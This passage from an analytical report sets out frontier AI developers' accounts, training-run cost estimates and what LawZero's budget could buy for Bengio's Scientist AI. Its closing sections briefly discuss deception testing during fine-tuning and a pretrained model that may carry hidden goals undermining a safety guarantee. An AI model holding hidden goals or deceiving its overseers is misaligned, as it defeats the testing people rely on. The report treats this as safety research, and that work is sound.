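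This is arguably the fairest measure of what it took to build a frontier developer from nothing, since LawZero would also start without revenue. But it still makes the challenger's chances look better than they are. Anthropic paid for much of its growth from sales, gave staff part of their pay in shares, and used data centres that its suppliers had built with their own capital. It also used a training method that others had already shown to work, at a time when a competitive model cost much less.

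### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI has yet to publish accounts of this kind. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 results public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. Costs for the whole company were about $93 million a day, so LawZero's C$300 million would have covered 2.3 days. Anthropic's operating costs ran at almost exactly the same annual rate in the first half of 2026.

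OpenAI paid close to half of the $34 billion to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. This is only a rough guide to OpenAI's computing bill, because Microsoft has also been entitled to a share of OpenAI's revenue and OpenAI rents from other suppliers. OpenAI's computing spending is growing about threefold a year, according to You's estimate. If the payments to Microsoft were mostly for computing, that growth would bring the 2026 bill to about $50 billion. This figure is extrapolated from a single year and should carry less weight than Anthropic's reported figures.

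Both companies' large net losses are a poor guide to what they spend. Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but about $72.4 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares. The company's obligation to the noteholders grew as the company became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense although no cash changes hands. OpenAI's net loss of $60.4 billion in 2025 was almost three times its operating loss. Treating net losses as research budgets would make the safety programmes look several times smaller, relative to frontier budgets, than they are.

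SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, is harder to assess. Parekh reports that its AI business drove its first profit since it became a public company in June, but much of that business consists of renting chips to a competitor. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing on SpaceX's Nvidia chips through 2029. SpaceX may use a chip it buys to train xAI's models or rent it to Anthropic, and the purchase looks the same in either case. Its total AI spending is therefore an upper limit on its spending on xAI's research, and probably well above the actual amount.

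### Capital expenditure

The same problem is greater at the large technology companies. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, much of it in data centres and chips, and in Amazon's case some of it in warehouses. This capital expenditure is not a training budget, although news reports often compare it with the budgets of small research groups. The data centres will be used for years, and they run search engines, advertising systems and office software as well as AI models. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also rent a large part of their data centre capacity to other companies.

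Capital expenditure can be a poor measure of spending on AI research. Anthropic reported capital expenditure of $482 million in the first half of 2026, about a twentieth of its computing expense, because it rented nearly all its computing. The capital expenditure figure alone therefore understates the size of its operation. Alphabet owns its data centres, so the cost of similar work there appears first as capital expenditure.

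One company's capital expenditure overlaps heavily with another's commitments. Anthropic has committed to pay Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion, and the equipment Google buys to supply this computing capacity counts towards Alphabet's capital expenditure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, so some of their money goes to Anthropic and returns to them as payment for cloud services.

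Anthropic's accounts will soon become harder to compare with its earlier ones. Under a project called Anthropic Direct, it will lease chips and equip data centres that partners build and run. Tully writes that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, so this change could move very large sums out of simple rental payments. Under US accounting rules, some long leases count as borrowing, so part of each payment appears as interest rather than as an operating cost. If Anthropic's leases fall under those rules, its reported computing expense could rise more slowly than its actual computing payments.

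### Spending on new designs

The accounts include no figure for research into new architectures. This is a serious gap because the annual ratios compare a frontier developer's spending on all its research with LawZero's spending on a single approach. Most of Anthropic's research compute presumably goes into improving the method it already uses. At first-half rates, 1% of that compute would be about US$120 million a year, nearly three times what LawZero could spend annually with C$300 million over five years. Anthropic would therefore outspend LawZero on different designs if it devoted 0.4% of its research compute to them.

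How much Anthropic spends on alternative architectures is unknown, and the accounts are compatible with heavy spending or almost none. A frontier developer has commercial reasons to look for a better architecture and would keep quiet about a promising one. It has less reason to pursue a design whose main merit is safety, especially if that design gives up some of the abilities that customers pay for. The accounts do show that Anthropic could afford the work. If LawZero published a convincing result, Anthropic could repeat the work with a budget equal to LawZero's entire government commitment, with little effect on its quarterly results.

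A rival with hundreds of times its budget is a threat to an organisation that wants to sell the new system itself. But LawZero is a non-profit whose founder wants AI to become safer, so it could count adoption by a frontier developer as success. Its budget would then need to cover only the work of producing evidence strong enough to persuade such a developer to adopt the system.

The accounts also do not settle how to divide the cost of computing that several activities share. A developer can use the same chips to answer customers during the working day and to run experiments at night. It has to decide how to assign the cost of idle hours between these uses, and a different rule would give a different research total. For this reason, Anthropic's statement that less than a third of its computing served customers is an estimate. An error of a few percentage points would amount to hundreds of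 millions of dollars over six months, more than all the money promised to LawZero.

There are no separate accounts for individual models either. According to Sacra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. One could assign the cost of training that model to either product or split it between them. The cost of the experiments that preceded the training is also hard to assign, because their results may also have gone into the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models, and some will be useful only for models that Anthropic has not yet trained.

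## What a training run costs and what the safety budgets would buy

Developers do not report the cost of training individual models in their accounts, so outsiders estimate it from the amount of arithmetic that training requires and the price of the chips. They measure the arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication.

### From parameters to dollars

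The estimate starts from N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the network), and D, the number of tokens in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

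The next step converts this arithmetic into hours of work for one chip:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It falls below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the number format most common in training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. It assumes less for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating text. For well-run pretraining on H100s, 40% is reasonable.

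Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run takes about 25 million chip-hours, or three and a half months on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $51 million. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has roughly the same number of parameters and training tokens, and Meta reported in 2024 that it took about 31 million H100-hours, so the estimate is about 20% below the reported figure.

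For developers that own their chips, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of a training run from the value the hardware loses during it, rather than from rental prices. The paper assumes that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones come onto the market. At that rate, a chip that costs $40,000 with its share of the servers and network costs about $1.47 an hour to use, plus electricity. Across the models studied, estimates based on public rental prices were about twice as high. A safety programme without its own data centre would pay something closer to the rental price.

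Many developers no longer publish N or D, so outsiders count chips instead. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the resources going into AI, used satellite images of an Arizona data centre and other evidence to study OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million. The cost would be $130 million if every input were at its low end and $1.2 billion if every input were at its high end. Such estimates are good enough to tell a $50 million run from a $500 million one, but not to rank two runs of similar size.

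### Estimates from GPT-4 to Grok 4

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that were each among the ten largest by training compute when released. Their data end in 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. They found that the cost of the final training run, including electricity, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The most expensive run was GPT-4's, at $40 million, followed by that of Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million.

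The same study estimates that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the run. OpenAI's supplier could use the chips for other work before and after, so only a small part of their price counts towards the cost of GPT-4, but someone had to pay the $800 million up front. A safety programme can avoid that expense by renting, if a supplier will lease it thousands of connected chips at once for a few months.

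Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of GPT-4 and three other models. They put the hardware cost of developing GPT-4, including experiments, at $90 million, compared with $40 million for the training run alone. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost across the four models, counting their shares in the company.

The largest publicly announced run was projected to cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that a run costing nearly that much was likely that year. The most expensive run with a detailed public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, whether calculated from rental prices or from depreciation and electricity. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the record cost in Epoch AI's database had risen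 roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to about $400 million in 2023 dollars. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have taken the record to about $740 million.

We cannot yet conclude that costs have fallen behind the trend, because the database can include only models about which something is known, and the leading developers now disclose very little. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and training compute fivefold. These rates are consistent because chips also deliver 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. If the cost of the largest run grew at this rate after Grok 4, it would have reached about $1.7 billion by July 2026, but nobody outside the companies can check this. The largest runs of 2026 probably cost between several hundred million dollars and a few billion.

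The final training run for a new flagship model can cost less than the previous model's, even as the developer's total spending on research compute rises. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, although its total spending on research compute was on course to nearly double, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### The experiments behind the final run

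Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is the best-known attempt to separate the cost of final training runs from everything else. It relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research computing to $2 billion in 2024 and the total with training to $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, cost about $500 million, or roughly a tenth of that total.

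The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections, and the two-year assumption is a guess. But even if OpenAI's research compute had been only $4 billion, the final runs would have been an eighth of it. OpenAI spent the rest on smaller trial runs, model-generated training data, basic research, and models it never released.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

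| Developer | Twelve-month period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The share MiniMax spent on final training runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, because followers can learn what works from the leaders and skip many experiments. Followers can also train on a leading model's answers, and Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. MiniMax's share fits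 the prediction but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle whether it holds.

The two Chinese companies are a closer match for LawZero than OpenAI is. LawZero's C$300 million commitment, about US$215 million, is almost equal to the US$216 million that Z.ai spent on research compute in one year. An organisation of that size can train language models and find customers for them. But Z.ai used methods that others had shown to work, and LawZero's money also has to cover salaries and may have to last several years.

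Developers pay for experiments because a large run can disappoint. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI seems to have judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, despite GPT-4.5's enormous training run. Unlike OpenAI, a safety programme that put its whole grant into one run could not absorb such a result.

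It is hard to say how many experiments LawZero would need. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes, in total, 1.2 to 4 times the computing used in its final training run, based on evidence from GPT-3 and models of its generation. OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was about ten. That ratio covers all of the company's research, including work on products and later models, so it probably overstates the needs of a group with one project. The lower range comes from teams that mostly enlarged a design they already understood. Scientist AI falls between these cases because its network and training techniques are familiar, but its objective and its sorted data are new.

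Final runs have also become small relative to the computing that developers own or rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic 1.2 million and xAI 615,000. If each company could have used all its chips for one job, xAI would have repeated Grok 4's training in about 17 days and OpenAI in about six. A frontier developer can test an idea at nearly full scale and discard the result, while a safety programme would have at most one attempt.

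### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model DeepSeek-V3 and reported a training cost of US$5.576 million, which appeared to contradict all this. Many people took this as the price of building a frontier model, in which case LawZero's first donations would have paid for five.

The formula shows that the figure is credible for what it covers. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million H800-hours of pretraining, which implies that the chips ran at 35% of the peak speed given above. This is plausible, especially as DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a less precise format that the chips handle faster. Shorter stages after pretraining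 brought the total to 2.788 million hours, which DeepSeek multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get the figure.

The figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data, according to the technical report that gives it. It also excludes salaries. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $82 million to buy at the $40,000 apiece assumed earlier. The model also learned from the output of a separate DeepSeek reasoning model, and the figure leaves out the cost of developing that model.

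If final runs made up the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies in the table, the computing behind DeepSeek-V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million, still a small sum by American standards. This is a rough guess, because DeepSeek may have been unusually frugal or spread the same experiments over several models.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers only the last step, after everything before it had succeeded. DeepSeek made the standard two-stage method cheaper, after several years of published work by other companies and several earlier models of its own, and was not looking for a new paradigm. The figure is therefore not an estimate of what a new paradigm would cost, since a group testing a new objective cannot know in advance which run will be the last.

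The figure is still encouraging for LawZero in one respect, because DeepSeek-V3 was much better than the original GPT-4 despite using far less computing. A good part of the saving came from its network design and efficient software, and Scientist AI can use those improvements for free if it keeps today's networks, as LawZero intends. Savings in reinforcement learning would help it less, since the Predictor is not allowed to learn from the effects of its answers. If the recipe worked, LawZero could easily afford a first complete model of DeepSeek-V3's size.

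### What the safety budgets would buy

Older estimates often assume an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At that price, US$100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Prices have since risen. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of actual deals at $2.74 in mid-October, and a median advertised price of $3.53. US$100 million buys 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the transaction price and 4.0 × 10²⁵ at the advertised price.

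The rise is unusual for a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a report on a Korean news site, cited figures from the trading platform Ornn that put the H100's rental price at $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Companies that could not get newer chips had turned to old ones. This undermines the assumption that hardware steadily loses value. A developer that bought H100s in 2023 can still train cheaply, while a newcomer has to pay the higher rent.

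Newer chips are not an easy way to cut the cost. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in the format used here. In early September it rented for $6.75 an hour on Ornn, which was slightly cheaper than the H100 for the same amount of computing. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $9.52 an hour by 28 November, or about $4.20 for the computing an H100 does in an hour. The two sources may measure prices differently, so the rise is approximate.

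The next table assumes that each programme spends all its money on H100s at 40% utilisation, with the pound at US$1.30. No programme could spend its whole budget this way, so the figures are upper limits.

| Budget | In US dollars | Chip-hours at $2.74 | FLOP at $2.74 | FLOP at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's cancelled machine-learning award, £18 million | $23 million | 9 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
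| Conjecture's investment, about £20 million | $26 million | 9 million | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| LawZero's launch fund | $30 million | 11 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Safeguarded AI, £59 million | $77 million | 28 million | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| LawZero's government commitment, up to C$300 million | $215 million | 78 million | 11 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 × 10²⁵ |

At $2.74 an hour, the three smallest budgets would each pay for between 60% and 80% of GPT-4's final training run, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and finished in 2022. LawZero's government money would reach about 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that no model in Epoch AI's database had passed before Grok 3 in February 2025. The comparison with individual models looks like this at $2.74 an hour:

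| Final training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Runs that C$300 million would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 28 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | $38 million | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ | $19 million to $96 million | 2 to 11 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | About 2.6 × 10²⁶ | $510 million | 0.4 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | $670 million | 0.3 |

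The costs of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are calculated from chip-hours, and those of the other two from FLOP. The choice matters for Grok 4 because Epoch AI's figures of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million chip-hours together imply a utilisation of 57%, which is very high unless xAI did part of the work in a faster format. At 40% utilisation, the run would take 350 million chip-hours, and C$300 million would buy less than a quarter of it. If the largest runs have continued to grow fivefold a year, that sum would have bought only about a twentieth of the largest run in mid-2026.

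These comparisons assume that LawZero could spend all the money on a single run. Suppose instead that it spends half of the C$300 million on computing, roughly in line with the staff share in Cottier and colleagues' estimates, and that final runs take the same share of the computing as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. LawZero would then have between $10 million and $24 million for its final run. That buys between 5 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3 used but less than GPT-4. With the lower ratio of 1.2 to 4 for experiments, the final run could reach between 1.4 and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4o's. LawZero could plausibly build a complete model with computing typical of 2023 or 2024. Better techniques would make it more capable than the models of those years, but it would still be far behind the current frontier.

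Waiting for cheaper chips would not help. At the current trend, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, but the computing used by the largest training runs grows fivefold, so the share of such a run that a fixed sum can buy falls by about 70% a year. Programmes that rent chips may do even worse, because the trend is based on purchase prices and rents have recently risen.

Scientist AI has a cost that ordinary models do not, because LawZero must sort the data before training. If a model does the sorting, it needs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads. A sorting model with 30 billion parameters would use 9 × 10²³ FLOP to read 15 trillion tokens, which costs about $1.7 million at 40% utilisation. Writing out a sorted version of the same length would be slower and, at 10% utilisation, would cost a further $7 million, nearly as much as training DeepSeek-V3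 at current prices. On these estimates, LawZero could afford to sort a full dataset a few times but not dozens of times, though the costs depend on an algorithm it has yet to publish.

Fine-tuning an existing model changes the cost much more than any of these adjustments. OpenAI made its o-series reasoning models by training existing models further, and Epoch AI assumed that this took between 1% and 30% of the computing used to train the original model. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, which anyone can download, the same percentages come to between about $60,000 and $1.9 million at $2.74 an hour. LawZero's launch fund would have covered fifteen attempts at the upper figure. For a model of Grok 4's size, the range is roughly $10 million to $290 million, and LawZero would also need the owner's permission. The o-series figures include reinforcement learning, so they are only a rough guide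 to the cost of training on a fixed, sorted dataset. Still, LawZero can afford many experiments on open models of moderate size, and the money promised in September would let it repeat the successful ones on larger models.

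## What small experiments can prove about a new paradigm

Since LawZero cannot afford a frontier model, Bengio plans to demonstrate Scientist AI on a small scale and use the results to persuade others to fund a larger version. The plan depends on how well small models predict the behaviour of large ones. They predict capability fairly well, with some expensive exceptions, but they predict safety much less well.

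### Extrapolating from small models

Frontier developers face the same problem whenever they plan a large training run. They deal with it by using scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or training compute. A common form for compute is:

error = E + A ÷ Cᵅ

A scaling law of this form predicts a model's error as E + A ÷ Cᵅ, where C is the training compute and E is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers choose A and α to fit their results. A larger α means that the reducible error, A ÷ Cᵅ, falls faster as compute grows. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports laws of this general kind across different network designs and datasets, with exponents that depend on the details.

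To estimate α for a new design, researchers train it at several small sizes and record the lowest error at each level of compute. On a log-log plot of reducible error against compute, the points fall close to a straight line whose slope gives α. The researchers then extend the line to the level of compute for the model they hope to build.

Suppose an established design has a reducible error of 1.00 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and every tenfold increase in compute cuts that error by 15%. A new design starts at 1.20, but every tenfold increase cuts its error by 20%.

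| Training compute (FLOP) | Established design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 10²¹ | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 10²² | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The new design catches up with the established one at 10²¹ FLOP, and at 10²⁶ the established design would need about 70 times as much compute to match it. Researchers who compared the two only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would probably abandon the new design. A team that measured the slopes could predict the reversal from the first three rows, in which the new design's disadvantage shrinks from 20% to 13% to 6%.

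However, small errors in the measured rate of improvement would change this forecast a lot. If the new design really improved by 18% per tenfold increase in compute, the lines would cross at about 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²¹. At 16%, they would cross beyond 10³³ FLOP, far more than anyone could run.

### Innovations that needed little compute

The most encouraging evidence for a small laboratory comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. They range from the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, to better ways of dividing work among chips. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, and noted the hardware's speed where the paper gave it.

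Barnett studied whether governments could slow AI progress by capping the compute available to researchers. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations studied, as would a cap of eight H100 chips.

By Barnett's figures, half of the 36 innovations on his list each took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which costs about $2,000 at $2.74 per H100-hour. Nine of these took almost no compute. Most of the nine perform the same calculations more efficiently, so their inventors could show that the results were unchanged without training a whole model. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could now do in little more than a day. All 36 innovations together took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $2.9 million at the same price, which is about a tenth of LawZero's launch fund.

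Changes to the training objective, the closest parallel to Scientist AI, were among the more expensive entries. Two such changes are multi-token prediction, in which a network learns to predict several tokens at once, and fill-in-the-middle, in which it learns to supply a missing passage. Each appears twice in the list, once for the original work and once for DeepSeek's tests. These four entries used between 6.6 × 10²² and 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $130,000 to $740,000. LawZero could easily afford such sums, but both changes depart much less from ordinary pretraining than Scientist AI does.

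These figures understate what the research cost. Barnett could count only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and often the later work showing that an idea still helped in much larger models. The list also includes only ideas that Meta and DeepSeek eventually adopted, whereas a laboratory choosing among untested ideas has to pay for the bad ones too.

Some innovations also needed many chips for a short time. One method of dividing up training needed hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s, though it used negligible compute overall. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, total compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which would still cost only about $2 million at the same rental price.

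### Gains that appear only at scale

Barnett measured the cost of introducing an idea, which can be far less than the cost of finding out how valuable it is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how valuable the Transformer was by comparing it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained both at several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters.

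The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the Transformer's reducible error by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%, almost the same rates as in the imaginary example. By extending the lines, the researchers estimated that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and that even an early version of the Transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage at 2023 levels.

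Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale. The savings also overlapped. In small models, these improvements and the move from the LSTM together reduced compute 7.9-fold, although multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7-fold. A team developing a new architecture therefore cannot assume it will get the full benefit of every published improvement on top of its own idea.

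The correction of a mistaken scaling law was a second improvement whose benefit grew with scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from experiments that developers should put most of any extra compute into a larger network and relatively little into more text. Two years later, a DeepMind team found that the network and the text should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the original study. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the mistaken rule did little harm within the range OpenAI had tested, but wasted almost three-quarters of the compute at the scale of 2023.

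Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made training about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer and the corrected scaling law account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that small tests can make a transformative idea look modest, and that some ideas might do worse than existing methods until someone tries them at scale. A safety programme with such an idea would have trouble raising the money to prove it at scale.

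Their extrapolation also shows how uncertain such forecasts are. It starts from runs of about 10¹⁷ FLOP and ends at 1.3 × 10²², roughly 100,000 times as much. The straight lines fit the small models almost perfectly, but if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the estimated total gain would fall to 485-fold or rise to 35,860-fold. Better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the difference, since researchers have spent far more effort on tuning Transformers. Scientist AI would be at the same disadvantage in a comparison with ordinary training, because nobody has had years to find the best settings for its objective.

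Some evidence counts against the importance of scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of published models, found that changes in the exponents had contributed very little to progress. But published models differ in many ways at once, so the cause of an improvement is hard to isolate. The controlled comparison is stronger evidence about the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, even though its models were tiny.

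*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have discovered algorithms suited to large scales because they were scaling up. It illustrates an extreme case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. Raising A from 10 to 100 changes nothing when T is 10, but makes the model ten times more capable when T is 100. On this view, a small laboratory might find good algorithms for small models if it looked for them. These would be useful for a cheap guardrail, but less so for the full agent that Bengio eventually wants, which has to compete at the largest scale.

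In an earlier study, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues covered more designs and much larger models. They trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. One design was the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search. At the smallest size, it narrowly beat the ordinary Transformer on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, by 57.1 to 56.9. At the largest size, it scored lower, at 78.3 to the Transformer's 81.5. The Performer, designed to handle long texts with less computation, hardly benefited from scale. Going from the "base" to the "large" size reduced its perplexity, a measure of pretraining error, by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary Transformer.

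None of the alternatives improved with scale as well as the ordinary Transformer. This may be partly because all ten designs used a training setup that Google had developed for Transformers. Scientist AI partly avoids this problem, since it can keep the Transformer and change only the objective and the data.

Tay and colleagues also found that pretraining error could be misleading, so a model with a low error still needs to be tested on what it can do. Their largest Funnel Transformer, a design that shortens the text as it passes through the network, had the same pretraining score as the second-largest ordinary Transformer, but it scored 68.0 on the SuperGLUE benchmark, compared with 78.3 for the ordinary model.

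LawZero could reduce the uncertainty considerably by testing at larger scales than Gundlach and colleagues did. Five runs, one at each power of ten from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP, would cost about $2.1 million in rented chips, not counting failed attempts. The extrapolation to a model the size of Grok 4 would then cover a factor of 500 instead of 100,000. If the new objective kept pace with ordinary training over all five runs, a funder would have good reason to pay for the next one.

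### LawZero's two experiments

Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours in April 2026. In the first, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, using the Scientist AI objective and the sorted data. It would compare each one with an ordinary open model of the same size trained on the same raw text. In the second, it would fine-tune a larger existing model on the same objective.

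The first experiment could show that the method works, which is uncertain with a new objective. It could also show whether the change makes a model more honest and whether it reduces capability. Bengio expects capability to improve, because the system has to break its reasoning into separate statements and look for causes, which should help it in unfamiliar situations. Small models are well suited to testing this prediction. LawZero could withhold a whole subject or period from training and see which model performs better on it.

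LawZero cannot directly compare the Predictor's training error with an ordinary model's, because the Predictor's error measures how well it judges statements, while an ordinary model's measures how well it predicts the next token. A fair comparison will need tests that work for both models, such as questions with known answers.

Training on the same text may also take more compute under the new objective. When the Predictor learns that someone made a claim, it must also estimate whether the claim is true. Another component, the Explainer, proposes further statements that might explain what the person said. If this doubled the compute required, a Scientist AI that matched an ordinary model trained on the same text would still have used twice as much compute. LawZero should therefore compare the models at equal compute as well as on equal data.

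One assumption that particularly needs testing is that the Predictor will learn from the facts in its training data, which are mostly mathematical or scientific, to answer factual questions in general, including questions about psychology or politics, where it has seen little except people's opinions. Bengio and colleagues make this assumption but say it needs empirical support. If it fails, Bengio expects the Predictor to answer with probabilities far from 0 and 1. Such answers might be honest, but a guardrail that was unsure about most actions would either block too many of them or let harmful ones through. A model of a few billion parameters should be enough to reveal a serious failure of this kind.

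The second experiment would produce a system that is much more capable for the money and therefore closer to practical use. Bengio would prefer to start from a model that has not yet been through reinforcement learning. LawZero would test the model for deception repeatedly during fine-tuning, and Bengio hopes its honesty will steadily improve with no loss of capability. That result would be useful evidence for companies, because they could apply the same fine-tuning to models they already own.

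Fine-tuning loses the mathematical guarantee because the proof depends on where training starts. The main theorem has this form:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Networks with random parameters can be grouped, before any training, by their error on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any such group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a random network is very unlikely to make the coordinated errors about harm that a harmful plan requires. They expect C to be small because the objective never rewards a network for the effects of its predictions.

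Fine-tuning starts from an existing language model rather than a random network. If earlier training has left that model with hidden goals, the share of dangerous networks at the start could be close to one, and the theorem would then rule out nothing. Fine-tuning might still remove those goals, but LawZero would have to show this by testing.

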